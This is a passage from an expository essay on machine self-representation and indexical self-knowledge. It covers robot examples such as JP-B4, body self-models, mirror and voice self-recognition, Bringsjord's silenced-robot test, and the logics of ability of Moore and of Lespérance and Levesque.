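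In the copy, the token meets the third criterion, because an action on "JP-B4" is an action on the copy. It is unclear whether the token meets the second criterion, because the copy's sensors use it for facts about the copy, while the radio uses it for facts about the original. If only the sensors used it, the token would work like "I" in Kaplan's account, with the same symbol standing for a different robot in each machine. The ambiguity comes from using one string both as the robot's internal token and as a public name.

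If the ten warehouse robots shared a program containing the check "if *x* is robot 7, go to the charger", all ten would leave for the charger whenever robot 7 ran low on battery. An engineer would normally write "if *x* is `my_id`" instead, and store a different value of `my_id` in each robot. All ten could then receive the same message about robot 7, and only the robot whose `my_id` was "robot 7" would go to the charger.

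In this design "robot 7" is still a third-person description, and the comparison with `my_id` does the work of the bridging belief "I am robot 7". The shared program cannot supply the difference between the robots, so it has to come from the stored value or the hardware. It can also be wrong. If a technician accidentally put robot 3's memory card into robot 7, robot 7 would ignore reports of its own low battery and go to charge when robot 3 ran low. (Copies that have to share one decision raise a separate problem, which belongs to decision theory.)

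A token may also control only some of a robot's actions. Suppose JP-B4's programmers forgot to include the check in its routine for cleaning things. The robot would take itself to be repaired, but when it was dirty, it would go looking for itself. The third criterion covers every action on the token, so read strictly, it implies that "JP-B4" is not a self-representation at all, even when the robot is driving itself to the shop.

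That seems too strict. The patients who put cream on their reflections presumably still scratched their own itches. Anderson and Perlis partly allow for such cases in their account of people. They accept that different brain systems, such as those for vision and touch, may each have a self-representing token, and that these can count as the same token for practical purposes if they play the same role. A builder could go further and apply the third criterion to one routine at a time. A robot would then have a self-representation for repair but not for cleaning, and a successful trip to the repair shop would not show what the robot would do with other facts about itself.

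### Is the right role enough for a first-person thought?

One might object that JP-B4 could do everything correctly and still not think about itself the way a person does. Its token selects a branch of a routine, which seems to fall far short of understanding "I".

Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, holds that no program could understand "I". He relies on Saul Kripke's argument that people can understand the word only because they are directly acquainted with their own selves. Buechner takes the self to be the part of every conscious experience that makes the experience one's own. He claims that nobody can program a self or even a simulation of one, so a program has no self to be acquainted with. On his view, "I am here to help you" is no different for a chatbot from "## am here to help you".

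On this view, an artificial agent that uniquely fits some description D can know a lot about D but can never know that it is D. Adding the equation "me = D" to its knowledge base would not help, because it does not understand "me". The argument depends on the claim that a program cannot have a self, and Buechner leaves the main defence of that claim to a forthcoming book.

Anderson and Perlis could agree with Buechner about the equation "I am JP-B4". Adding it to the version of JP-B4 that only tows things would not get the robot to the shop. Buechner gives a parallel example about time. A program that stores "now = 3:05 PM 28 January 2024" will give the same answer two hours later, but a program that reads a clock each time will not make this mistake. The check in `get_to_repair` is more like reading a clock, because it connects the token to what the robot does. Buechner would reply that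 such a program still does not understand "now" or "I", even if it gives the right time or drives to the right place.

Some of Buechner's claims are about behaviour, though. He says that an artificial agent in Perry's supermarket could not form a plan to deal with the sugar it was spilling, and that agents without self-awareness would have no motive to get medicine for their own headaches. JP-B4 with the added check is a counterexample, at least for oil leaks, because it goes for repair whether or not it understands "I". Buechner concedes that a program with explicit instructions for what to do when a certain description appears in its knowledge base might solve the sugar problem.

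He doubts that this would work in general, because programmers cannot anticipate every situation. He connects this to the frame problem, one version of which is how a robot can work out what an action will change without checking everything it might change. If a room contains 20 objects with five features each, a robot that considered every set of possible changes to those 100 features would have to examine 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

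The frame problem is a serious problem for robots, but JP-B4's token does not obviously make it worse. The rules about leaks and repairs apply to any *x*, so the programmers do not need a separate rule for every way JP-B4 might start leaking. Even a robot that understood "I" would have to work out what would happen if it moved a table. Buechner says people use indexicals to solve some versions of the frame problem, but the difficulty in his table example does not depend on who moves the table.

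Another objection comes from work on moral responsibility. In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) ask what a machine would need to deserve praise or blame. They think a machine could in principle respond to reasons, predict consequences, compare alternatives and represent an action as wrong. The requirement they find difficult is that a responsible agent must be aware of its actions as its own.

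In Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's main example, the medical authorities hand out a substance that changes the colour of a person's nose if the person has COVID-19. Marta takes it, but a change in the light makes her nose look normal in the mirror, so she goes to the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta does not realise that the neighbour means her, she knows about the action but not that it is hers, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller would not hold her responsible for it. They say the example shows that first-person awareness is not a matter of having a variable, tag or name that belongs only to oneself.

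That conclusion seems to rule out JP-B4's way of representing itself. But "Marta" fails Anderson and Perlis's third criterion in this example, because if Marta decided that someone should send Marta home, she would not turn round herself. This example and the version of JP-B4 that goes looking for JP-B4 both show that having a name is not enough. The Marta example leaves open whether a name with the right connections to action would be enough.

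Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also recast Lewis's two gods as robots named after C3PO and R2D2 from *Star Wars*. Both robots know that C3PO is naming events out loud while R2D2 is beeping, but neither knows which robot it is. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller expect that a person with the same knowledge could easily tell which one they were, because the person would also have conscious experience. They acknowledge that this does not prove consciousness is necessary. A builder might instead give C3PO a signal from its own loudspeaker, and people could then dispute whether the signal gave C3PO first-person knowledge or only the corresponding behaviour.

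They leave that question open because philosophers disagree about what first-person representation is. Some explain it through conscious experience. If they are right, nobody can currently say whether a machine could be responsible, because nobody knows what a machine would need to be conscious. Others try to explain it without assuming consciousness. Sebastián, for example, proposes that basic first-person states get their content from their role in self-maintenance, the process by which living things keep up the conditions for their own survival. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself in this sense.

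Anderson and Perlis say their problem is "not a problem of consciousness", and they use a robot to keep the two issues apart. They ask what gives any information-carrying state its first-person form, whether or not the state is conscious. They count this question among what Chalmers calls the "easy" problems of consciousness, which concern what a mind does, rather than the "hard" problem of why there is any experience. Their account can therefore explain why JP-B4 goes to the shop even if Buechner is right that the robot understands nothing. It does not settle whether JP-B4 could deserve blame for leaving oil on the floor.

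Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) make a similar distinction in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*. "Cold" awareness is the information someone has when aware of something, without the sensations, and "phenomenal" awareness is the sensations themselves. A parent who is aware that the children are in the room has both. The researchers claim only cold awareness for their program, which starts with no notion of its goals. It observes its own actions, infers which goals would make sense of them and records how each action helped achieve those goals.

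Botelho and colleagues use "first-person meaning" for how much something matters to the system's own goals, which differs from what a symbol refers to. JP-B4 has a token that refers to JP-B4, and its rules lead it to get leaks repaired, but those rules do not represent why a leak would matter to JP-B4.

### Agents that have to describe themselves

JP-B4's programmers chose its token and wrote the check that made the token work. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (June 2026) tested whether agents would develop signals about themselves without anyone supplying the meanings. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, with no human text in their training and no word for "I".

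Two agents played a cooperative game in rounds of ten steps. Each had a private state, which was 0, 1 or 2, and a separate number called its context. At each step, an agent sent its partner one of six signals or stayed silent. It also chose two actions, one that depended on its own state and one that depended on its partner's. For the second, the correct action was

(*s* + *c* + *t*) mod 3,

where *s* was the partner's state, *c* the agent's own context and *t* the step, and "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. If the partner's state was 2, the agent's context was 4 and the step was 3, for example, the correct action was 0. An agent could not see its partner's state, so it had to rely on the partner's signals. It could see its own state only at the start of the round, so it had to remember it.

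The researchers counted a signal as indexical if it passed three tests. They used mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y* and is zero if the two are unrelated. For a signal *m* from an agent with state *s*ᵢ and context *c*ᵢ, whose partner has state *s*ⱼ:

- *I*(*m*; *s*ᵢ) must be much larger than *I*(*m*; *s*ⱼ), so the signal is mainly about its sender;
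- *I*(*m*; *c*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) must be close to zero, so that once the sender's state is known, its context tells you almost nothing more about the signal;
- performance must fall substantially when the agents cannot exchange signals.

In ten separate training runs, the agents developed signals that passed these tests. Communication raised their accuracy on the action that depended on the partner's state from 33 per cent (chance) to 91 per cent. Each run produced its own code. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, the signals gave almost no benefit on average and made performance worse in 51 of 90 combinations.

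These results are less surprising given that the agents cannot win the game without telling each other their states, and the paper acknowledges that such signals are expected from the task. The agents also didn't need a signal meaning "I". Each always knew which messages came from its partner, so a signal only had to convey something like "state 2", without indicating whose state it was.

Each agent then received an echo of its own last message. The system replaced a quarter of the messages with random ones, so the echo was sometimes wrong. Sending a signal carried a small penalty. Forcing an error in an agent's echo raised its probability of sending a signal at the next step by an average of 0.23, and this follow-up signal helped the partner choose correctly. Tests showed that the network's memory held a record of the message the agent had meant to send, which the agent could compare with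 the echo.

An agent might have learned to react to any extra input, so the researchers trained ten pairs in which the "echo" was the agent's own message from a different round. These agents learned the game equally well, but errors in the false echo had practically no effect on them. In another five pairs, each agent received its own message and its partner's, unlabelled and in random order. Changing the agent's own message raised its probability of signalling by 0.24, while changing its partner's raised it by 0.07. These agents had learned to tell which message was theirs.

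The signals do not meet Anderson and Perlis's third criterion, because no agent used them as the object of an action on itself. An agent remembered its own state, so it chose the action that depended on that state equally well with or without messages. The comparison with the echo is closer to what C3PO would need to tell that it was the robot speaking. But the comparison applied only to messages, and the experiment did not test whether an agent that could recognise its own message could also recognise that some other fact, such as a report of an oil leak, was about itself. The researchers do not claim that the agents were conscious.

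## How does a machine know which facts are about itself?

JP-B4 drives to the repair shop once its knowledge base contains `leaking_oil(JP-B4)`. Something has to add that entry, and at first the robot's only evidence is oil on the floor and several robots that might have spilled it.

### The regress

Suppose JP-B4 looks down and sees oil running down a metal torso. Anderson and Perlis assume it can see well enough to recognise a torso and reason well enough to conclude that some robot is leaking. It still needs a reason to store the leak under "JP-B4". A scratch on the chest plate would identify the torso as JP-B4's only if the robot already knew that JP-B4 had a scratch there. The robot could create a new token for this torso, as it would for any unfamiliar object, and store true facts about the torso there. But the repair routine checks for "JP-B4", so storing the leak under the new token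 would not send the robot to the shop.

The same difficulty faces any agent that learns about itself by identifying itself:

1. To get from "the F is leaking" to "I am leaking", it needs the bridging belief "I am the F".
2. It could infer "I am the F" from "I am the G" and "the G is the F".
3. It must then have learned "I am the G" in some way, and the same question arises again.

An agent seems to need some knowledge of itself before it can learn anything about itself, which threatens a regress. Anderson and Perlis conclude that some grasp of oneself cannot depend on identification, and they call this grasp the "essential prehension". The term refers to a mundane process rather than a special inner perception of a self. An agent's information systems can file certain facts under its self-representing token automatically, without the agent judging whose facts they are. If the agent had to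 judge by applying a rule, it could always ask whether it had applied the rule to the right thing, and the regress would start again.

### Filing by position

A robot that handles objects needs to know where they are in relation to it. The simplest way for an engineer to arrange this is to put the robot at the origin of its own coordinates, so that a box at (2, 0, 0) is two metres ahead. One perceived object will then always contain the point (0, 0, 0), and that object is the robot. Anderson and Perlis suggest a rule that uses this fact:

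- If the object that contains the origin has property F, store F(JP-B4).

When JP-B4 detects oil running down the object at the origin, it stores `leaking_oil(JP-B4)`. It does not have to recognise its torso, so the rule would still work if someone repainted the robot.

The rule is harder to apply when sensors move. A camera measures distances from its own lens. If the camera is bolted to the robot's body, the software can include a fixed correction for its position. But if the camera is on a flexible neck, the correction changes whenever the neck moves, so the robot needs a way to get another fact about itself, namely how its neck is bent.

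The robot also cannot see all of its body. When it reaches for a moving object, its camera has to follow the object even if the arm drops out of view. A robot with only the origin rule would have to look for an arm and check whether it was attached to the thing at the origin. The rule also depends on the robot's vision separating objects correctly. If JP-B4 were carrying a leaking barrel and its software mistook the robot and barrel for a single object, it would record the barrel's leak under "JP-B4".

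### Channels that carry facts about one agent

The sensor in a robot's elbow measures only the angle of that elbow. It is a self-specific channel, meaning that it can only carry facts about the agent it belongs to. The designers can therefore have its readings stored under the robot's identifier, "JP-B4", from the start, and the robot never has to work out which readings are about itself. They can do the same with a GPS receiver, storing its output as `at_location(JP-B4, x, y)`. A camera is different because it shows many objects. The text that reaches a language model is similarly mixed, since it contains facts about the user as well as the model.

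Such a sensor detects very little, though. The elbow sensor will not detect oil dripping from the elbow. A channel also stays self-specific only if the design keeps other agents' information out of it. Anderson and Perlis imagine search-and-rescue robots with direct access to one another's perceptions and beliefs, which would help them locate a beacon by triangulation. JP-B4 believes that a train is rushing towards it, while KQ-C5 believes that it must keep still to avoid a tiger. If the robots pool these beliefs without recording whose they are, JP-B4 may stand still and be hit by the train, while KQ-C5 may run and be caught by the tiger.

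Anderson and Perlis's full proposal combines position with self-specific channels. Let θ be the robot's joint angles and *B*(θ) the region of space that its body occupies when the joints are at those angles. The joint sensors supply θ, which also gives the position of a movable camera, and a stored map of the body supplies *B*(θ). The origin rule then becomes:

- If the robot sees property F at a point inside *B*(θ), store F(JP-B4).

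The robot now records oil dripping from the elbow under "JP-B4" because it already knows where its elbow is. This map of its body is just as important for touch. If JP-B4 had an artificial skin, a technician who knew where damage sensor 5x9Wz was could tell from its signal where the damage was. The robot would need the same knowledge to patch the right spot.

### The error that self-specific channels rule out

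A robot's elbow sensor may read 40 degrees when the elbow is bent to 55, but the reading always comes from the robot's own elbow. Philosophers call such information immune to error through misidentification. A person who feels an itch likewise does not wonder who is itching, as they might wonder who is shouting when they hear a distant shout. They can still be wrong about where the itch is, since people with amputations sometimes feel a limb that is no longer there.

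The rubber-hand illusion separates these two kinds of error. An experimenter hides a person's arm, puts a rubber one in view and touches both with a feather at the same time. The person may feel the touch in the rubber arm, but Anderson and Perlis point out that it still seems to the person to be in their own arm. The person is right about who is being touched but wrong about where, because vision has overridden the sense of limb position.

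The person also mistakes the arm they are looking at for their own. Immunity doesn't cover this error of identity, because sight is not a self-specific channel. A robot that used the combined rule could make the same mistake. If misleading images shifted its *B*(θ) onto a rubber arm, it would record a cut in the rubber as damage to itself.

Researchers have reproduced part of the rubber-hand illusion in robots. *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection* (2018) compares how far robots' and people's estimates of their hand's position drift when the rubber hand is at different distances. According to one earlier account, the brain accepts the rubber hand as its own once the probability passes a threshold. The paper argues against this account because people's estimates drift continuously, and it favours an account in which the brain blends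 the errors from the different senses.

*Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (2023) varied the angle between the real hand of iCub, a humanoid robot, and the hand it saw. At small angles, the robot relied mainly on vision to locate its hand, and at medium angles mainly on its joint sensors. At large angles, it did not use vision at all, and its estimate of its hand's position did not drift toward the seen hand. The experiments tested where the robot located its hand, but not whether it would act on damage to the wrong hand.

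Immunity also depends on how the agent is built. Anderson and Perlis say that self-attributions of mental states are immune if the agent can identify itself, can attribute mental states to particular objects, and has a mechanism for attributing them that respects those identifications. In a case they take from Hogan and Martin, a telepath named John can introspect other people's feelings as well as his own. He detects a feeling of sympathy and concludes that he is sympathetic, but the feeling is someone else's. A robot with crossed wires could make the same mistake.

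Anderson and Perlis accept that the guarantee is conditional. It fails when wires cross, so one might object that it is only a form of reliability. The unconditional version they consider is the truism that whenever a state seems to be one's own, it seems to be one's own. The conditional version is still more useful to an engineer, because it gives three things to check when a robot misattributes a state.

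### Robots that learn the shape of their own bodies

The combined rule needs a map of the body, which manufacturers normally supply. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) notes that an industrial arm ships with a fixed model of itself. It also describes an exception, a four-legged robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built in 2006, which worked out its own structure by comparing the results of its actions with those in a simulator.

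The machine had eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint and two tilt sensors. It first made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. It then generated 15 models of its body that might explain the data, and searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. It made that movement, revised the models and repeated the cycle. After 16 movements, it used the best model to plan a way of walking.

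The machine correctly worked out how its limbs were arranged in 13 of 30 runs. Two versions that chose their movements at random succeeded 7 and 8 times with about the same amount of computation. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The machine's estimate of the shortened leg was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the random versions. The machine also developed a new gait that kept it moving forward.

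The machine did not have to work out which body it was modelling, because its tilt sensors could measure only its own tilt and its commands could move only its own legs. The model therefore had a first-person role in walking, since a plan based on it moved the machine itself. But the machine had no token for itself under which to store other facts, so it could not have interpreted a report that "the four-legged robot is overheating".

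Lipson's group later replaced the tilt sensors and simulator with cameras and neural networks. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts which points in space a robot occupies. The model was accurate to about one per cent of the workspace, and the robot could use it to detect and locate damage, but the method needed five calibrated depth cameras. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes a robot with 12 degrees of freedom that used a single first-person camera to learn to predict its own movements. The robot was not told its shape, and it adapted its behaviour when parts were damaged.

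In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; journal version 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson trained a network to model a robot arm with four joints, using only one ordinary camera placed a metre away. The arm moved through its range of positions in nine-degree steps while the camera took 12,000 small images, of which the researchers kept 2,000 for testing. Given a point in space and the four joint angles, the network predicts whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera can see it there. Training adjusted the network until images built from these predictions matched the real ones.

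The network therefore learned something close to *B*(θ). To move the tip of the arm to a target, the program adjusted θ until the tip's predicted position reached the target. This method let the arm follow a three-dimensional spiral. A separate path-planning algorithm searched for routes around obstacles, using the arm's predicted shape to detect collisions. When the researchers then fitted a bent link, the camera images no longer matched the predictions. Retraining on sets of 10 to 10,000 new images reduced the error.

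Hu and colleagues, not the arm, identified which object in the picture was the arm. They painted it black and blue, placed it against a plain background and used colour to pick out its pixels. They also removed everything that stayed still, because only the arm moved. If a second arm of the same colours had been moving beside it, the second arm's pixels would have gone into the training images too. The origin rule would not have helped, because the object at the camera's origin was the camera.

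The finished network is an accurate model of a body. Another robot could use it as a third-person description to avoid bumping into the arm. The network guides the arm's own action only because θ comes from the arm's joint sensors and the chosen angles go to the arm's motors.

### Recognising one's own movements

A robot's reflection and the sound of its voice can both appear far outside *B*(θ), but the robot can still recognise them as its own by comparing the commands it sends with what its sensors pick up. Perry's shopper could have done something similar by waving at the man in the mirror. The comparison does not restart the regress, because an agent's record of its own commands is a self-specific channel.

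*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) describes an early robot that learned the typical delay between starting a movement and seeing something move. A later version from the same group used a statistical model to relate its motor activity to the motion it saw, and recognised itself in a mirror. Its builders suggested that the mirror test may only measure how well an agent adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

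*BrainCog* (2022) describes a test in which three identical robots moved their arms at random in front of a mirror at the same time. Because the robots looked the same, each had to identify its own reflection by movement. Each robot had learned how the angle of its arm related to the angle it saw. It used this to predict what its next movement would look like, then chose the reflection that matched best.

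*Robot self/other distinction* (2020) replaces the question "is this my body?" with "am I generating those effects in the world?" Its robot gathers evidence over time that its own actions cause what it sees. The two questions can have different answers. A robot pushing a trolley generates the trolley's movement, but the trolley is not part of its body, so a dent in the trolley is not damage to the robot.

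These robots gain something like a bridging belief, "I am the one on the left", but the tests do not require them to act on a further fact about that image. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues describe a simulated robot, Cogito, that does act on such a fact. It waves left and then right, and sees another agent make the same movements at the same times. Under one of its rules, two such matches mean the other agent is its reflection. It sees a red splotch on the reflection, infers that it has a splotch itself and wipes its own forehead.

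Cogito wipes its own forehead, a self-dependent action, based on a fact about a figure in a mirror. But its programmers wrote each rule for this test, including the rule about what mirrors show. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) similarly criticizes most work on robot self-recognition as largely engineered.

### Whose voice is that?

Brody, Perlis and Shamwell came across this problem by accident. They had programmed Alice, a Baxter robot, to respond to any utterance containing the word "Julia" by finding a second robot, named Julia, pointing at it and saying "I see Julia and I am pointing at her". Alice sometimes did this correctly but then repeated it every few seconds, because it heard "Julia" in its own sentence and treated the sentence as a new command. Alice used "I" correctly each time but did not recognize the voice as its own.

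Brody, Perlis and Shamwell (2015) explain in *Who's Talking?* that labels are a poor way for a machine to recognize its own voice, because people can misplace, misread or copy them. A memory of having said a sentence is not enough either, since a person might repeat the words later and expect a response. Their solution uses an efference copy, a copy of a command that the machine keeps to compare with what it then perceives. If the incoming sound matches what the machine is saying at that moment, it should treat the voice as its own. Otherwise it should assume that someone else is speaking and respond.

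They tested the comparison by sending a sound file of the sentence "Hello, human. I'm very pleased to meet you." to the loudspeaker and comparing the file with microphone recordings of four sentences. The recording of the same sentence matched poorly because of noise, but it scored well above two sentences with different wording. A recording with "cheesed" in place of "pleased" scored highest.

That result shows that someone who spoke a similar sentence in time with Alice could pass for Alice, so recognising one's own voice by ear is not immune to misidentification. Brody and colleagues accept that their robots can be fooled, and compare them to a person who tries to lift a numb arm while a hidden string pulls it up. In the design they propose, the answer to "is this me?" would decide whether Alice responded, which would give that answer a first-person role, but the experiment they report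 covers only whether the sounds match.

### The robot that was not silenced

Bringsjord's best-known experiment uses a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each receive one of five pills, of which three are harmless and two make a robot unable to speak. A tester then asks the robots which pill they took, which they do not know. In an e-mail quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness*, Bringsjord says the challenge requires a robot to use a counterpart of the pronoun "I" and to justify its answer.

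In the 2015 demonstration, the researchers tapped three small Nao robots on the head instead of giving them pills, and muted two of them. When the tester asked which pill they had received, each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a silencing pill, failed, and tried to say "I don't know". Only one made a sound. It heard itself, tried the proof again and announced that it now knew the answer. Its reasoning was:

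1. A robot that has taken a silencing pill cannot speak afterwards.
2. I took either a silencing pill or a harmless one.
3. I have just spoken.
4. So I took a harmless one.

The third step is the only one that depends on the robot recognising itself. In a simulated version, Bringsjord and colleagues gave the robot this step directly, as a formula containing a special first-person symbol, I*. They explain that the formula replaces a complex process of hearing and recognising one's own voice, which they did not model. The question put to the theorem prover also refers to the robot by the name R3, so something has to link R3 with I*, but the premises they list do not include that link.

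Bringsjord and colleagues say only that the speaking physical robot could hear itself and updated its knowledge base. Brody and colleagues think it relied on the equivalent of a name tag. If so, the robot drew the right conclusion from a first-person fact that its programmers had labelled for it. Bringsjord does not believe that any of these robots are self-conscious, and describes the work as engineering to pass a test.

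The test also could not have detected a muted robot mistaking the third robot's voice for its own. Such a robot would have heard "I don't know", gone through the same four steps and wrongly concluded that it had taken a harmless pill, but it could not have said so aloud. The researchers could have checked for this mistake by asking the robots to answer by raising an arm.

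## How can self-knowledge be written into a formal theory of action?

Bringsjord's robots used formal proofs to work out which pill they had taken. A planning robot can use the same kind of reasoning to work out whether it can reach a goal, but its programmers first have to define what it takes to be able to do something. Physical ability is not enough, because a person who is physically able to dial a safe's combination still can't open the safe without knowing the combination. A definition of ability therefore has to cover what the agent knows, including what it knows about itself.

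### Moore's account of ability

Planning programs of the 1970s stored a list of preconditions with each action. To push an object, a robot had to be in the same place as the object. A programmer could add "the agent knows the combination" to the list for opening a safe, and "the agent knows the number" to the list for making a phone call. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1980) looked for a single principle behind such cases and proposed that the agent has to know which action a description refers to. "Dial the combination of the safe" describes an action, but an agent can't use that description without knowing that the combination is 11L-22R-33L.

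On Moore's definition, an agent *A* can achieve a result *P* by doing a simple action *Act* if:

1. *A* knows which action "*Act*" describes.
2. *A* knows that it is possible for *A* to do it, and that *P* will be true if *A* does.

Moore defines knowledge using possible worlds. A world is compatible with what John knows if, for all he knows, it is the actual one. John knows whatever is true in all these worlds. If he does not know the combination, "the combination of the safe" refers to different numbers in different worlds, while "11L-22R-33L" refers to the same numbers in all of them. A rigid designator is an expression that refers to the same thing in every world. Moore's first condition requires the agent to have a rigid designator for the action, and he compares this designator to a program that a computer can execute.

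The agent does not have to know every step of a plan in advance. If John has the combination on a piece of paper, he can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. Before he reads it, he does not know which numbers he will dial, but he knows that he will know them when he needs them. Moore therefore says that an agent can reach a goal by doing two actions in sequence if the first will put it in a position to reach the goal by doing the second.

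The second condition has to refer to the agent. Moore's formal definition again uses a rigid designator, to guarantee that the agent knows it is the one who can achieve the result. So John has to know of a particular man, who is in fact John, that the safe will open if that man dials. A planning program would refer to the agent with what Moore calls "the system's name for itself".

### Knowing who one is

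In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), Lespérance and Levesque objected that Moore's definition requires agents to know who they are in an objective way. They argued that this knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to act.

In their example, an agent *a* wants to pick something up. Suppose *a* knows that *a* is holding nothing and that there is an object where *a* is. It also knows that anyone with an empty hand who does `PICKUP` on a square with an object will end up holding it. But *a* may not know that it is *a*. For all it knows, it is some other robot on an empty square, so these facts about *a* are not enough for it to know that `PICKUP` will work.

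Suppose robot *a* knows that there is an object where it itself is standing, but does not know which robot it is. It can still pick the object up, so it does not need to know any fact about itself under the name *a*.

Moore's rigid designator does not provide the guarantee he wanted, because it is still a third-person name. It picks out the same individual in every world, but nothing in his worlds marks which individual the agent takes itself to be. His examples do not show this problem because they assume that John knows he is John.

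### A logic with a place for the agent

Lespérance and Levesque solve this by evaluating formulas at an index, a triple (*w*, *a*, *t*) of a possible world, an agent and a time. These triples are Lewis's centred worlds, and Lespérance and Levesque credit Lewis and Perry as their inspiration. A relation *K* connects each index to the indices that the agent cannot rule out. If *K* connects (*w*, *a*, *t*) to (*w*′, *a*′, *t*′), then for all agent *a* knows at time *t* in world *w*, it might be agent *a*′ at time *t*′ in world *w*′.

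The main expressions work as follows at an index (*w*, *a*, *t*):

- `self` refers to *a*, and `now` refers to *t*.
- `Know(φ)` is true if φ is true at every index that *K* connects to (*w*, *a*, *t*).
- `By(b, φ)` is true if φ is true at (*w*, *b*, *t*). It shifts the formula to another agent.
- `At(u, φ)` is true if φ is true at (*w*, *a*, *u*). It shifts the formula to another time.

The term `here` is short for the position of `self`. Lespérance and Levesque also require that at every index, the agent cannot rule out that index, so an agent can know only what is true. A further condition on *K* ensures that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

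The notation can distinguish a robot's knowledge that a particular robot has a low battery from its knowledge that its own battery is low. Suppose warehouse robot 7's battery is low and it has lost the stored value that tells it which robot it is. The only indices it cannot rule out are (*w*, robot 7, *t*) and (*w*, robot 3, *t*). Let `LOW` be true at an index if the agent of that index has a low battery. `By(robot 7, LOW)` is true at both indices, so robot 7 knows that robot 7 has a low battery. But `LOW` is true only at (*w*, robot 7, *t*), so `Know(LOW)` is false, and the robot does not know that its own battery is low. If it rules out being robot 3, it knows both `LOW` and `self = robot 7`.

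The definition of ability also needs a way to describe the results of actions. `Res(δ, φ)` means that it is physically possible for `self` to do δ next, and that φ must be true once `self` has done it. For a simple action δ and a goal φ, the definition is:

`Can(δ, φ) = ∃v Know(v = δ ∧ Res(δ, φ))`

Here *v* ranges over primitive actions, such as sending a grasping signal to the hand. The quantifier `∃v` ("there is an action *v*") stands outside `Know`, so δ must describe the same action at every index the agent cannot rule out. This is Moore's requirement that the agent know which action to take. The second part, `Res(δ, φ)`, is joined to the first by `∧` ("and") and must be true at each of those indices for the agent of that index. The formula contains no name for the agent, so a robot can meet the condition without knowing its name.

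Suppose robot 7 in the warehouse still cannot tell whether it is robot 7 or robot 3. Let `GO` be the action of driving to the charger. If the robot's goal is `CHARGING`, meaning that it is itself charging, then `Can(GO, CHARGING)` is true, because driving to the charger will work whichever robot it is. If the goal is `By(robot 7, CHARGING)`, meaning that robot 7 is charging, then `Can(GO, By(robot 7, CHARGING))` is false. Driving to the charger would succeed, but the robot cannot know that, because at the index where it is robot 3, the action would charge robot 3 instead.

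Lespérance and Levesque follow Moore's rule for plans with several steps. They do not cover plans that repeat an action while a condition holds. Moore covers these plans, but Lespérance and Levesque point out that his definition does not require the agent to know that the repetition will end.

### Picking up an object without coordinates

Lespérance and Levesque apply the logic to a robot called ROB, which moves on a grid without obstacles. It can move forward one square, turn left or right by 90 degrees, sense whether there is an object on its own square and what shape it has, and pick up or put down an object there. The effect of `PICKUP` is as follows:

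- If an object is on the agent's square and the agent is not holding anything, doing `PICKUP` will result in the agent holding that object.

This applies to every agent. Lespérance and Levesque avoid stating it about ROB, because ROB would then have to know that it was ROB to use the statement.

Suppose ROB and an object are both at (3, 5), and ROB knows that there is an object at (3, 5) and that its own hand is empty. ROB still may not be able to pick up the object, because for all it knows, it could be at (8, 2) with nothing on its square. The paper proves that knowing the object's coordinates is not enough in such cases.

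If ROB instead knows that there is an object `here`, it can pick one up. At every index ROB cannot rule out, there is an object on the agent's own square, so `PICKUP` succeeds even if those squares have different coordinates. ROB does not have to know which object it is. Another proof shows that ROB can know it will end up holding something that was on its square beforehand.

An object on the next square is only slightly harder. Let `POS(x)` be the coordinates of an object *x* and `ORI` the direction the robot is facing, as an angle. The position of *x* relative to the robot is

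`RPOS(x) = (POS(x) − here) × ROT(−ORI)`

where `ROT` is the matrix that rotates coordinates by the given angle. Suppose ROB is at (3, 5), facing 90 degrees, and the object is at (3, 6). The difference between their positions is (0, 1), and rotating it gives (1, 0), which means one square ahead. ROB does not have to do this calculation or know any of the numbers in it. If it knows that the object is at (1, 0) relative to itself and that its hand is empty, it can get hold of an object by moving forward and then picking up.

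Moore suggested breaking the action of putting one block on another into smaller actions, such as moving the hand to the first block's location and grasping it. On his account, the agent would then have to know where the blocks are. Lespérance and Levesque reply that knowing the blocks' absolute locations would not help a robot that did not know its own position and orientation.

The robot does not need to know the object's exact relative position. If it knows that the object is either on its own square or on the one ahead, it can sense first and then act on the result. If it knows only that the object is within *k* squares ahead, it can keep moving and sensing until it finds it. Lespérance and Levesque conclude that the agent must know of some procedure that will take it to the object. They find this requirement hard to build into an action called "go to where *x* is", because that description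 could cover any successful procedure and so resembles a goal more than an action.

### Finding oneself on a map

A robot with a map has the opposite problem, because the map gives absolute positions and the robot needs to know which way to go from where it is. Perry's hiker at Gilmore Lake could not use his guidebook for the same reason.

Lespérance and Levesque treat objects with distinctive shapes as landmarks. Suppose ROB's map shows that the only pyramid on the grid is at (8, 2). ROB is standing on that square with an empty hand, but doesn't know where it is. It can find out by sensing:

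1. The only pyramid is at (8, 2). (ROB knows this from the map.)
2. There is a pyramid here. (ROB learns this by sensing.)
3. So here is (8, 2).

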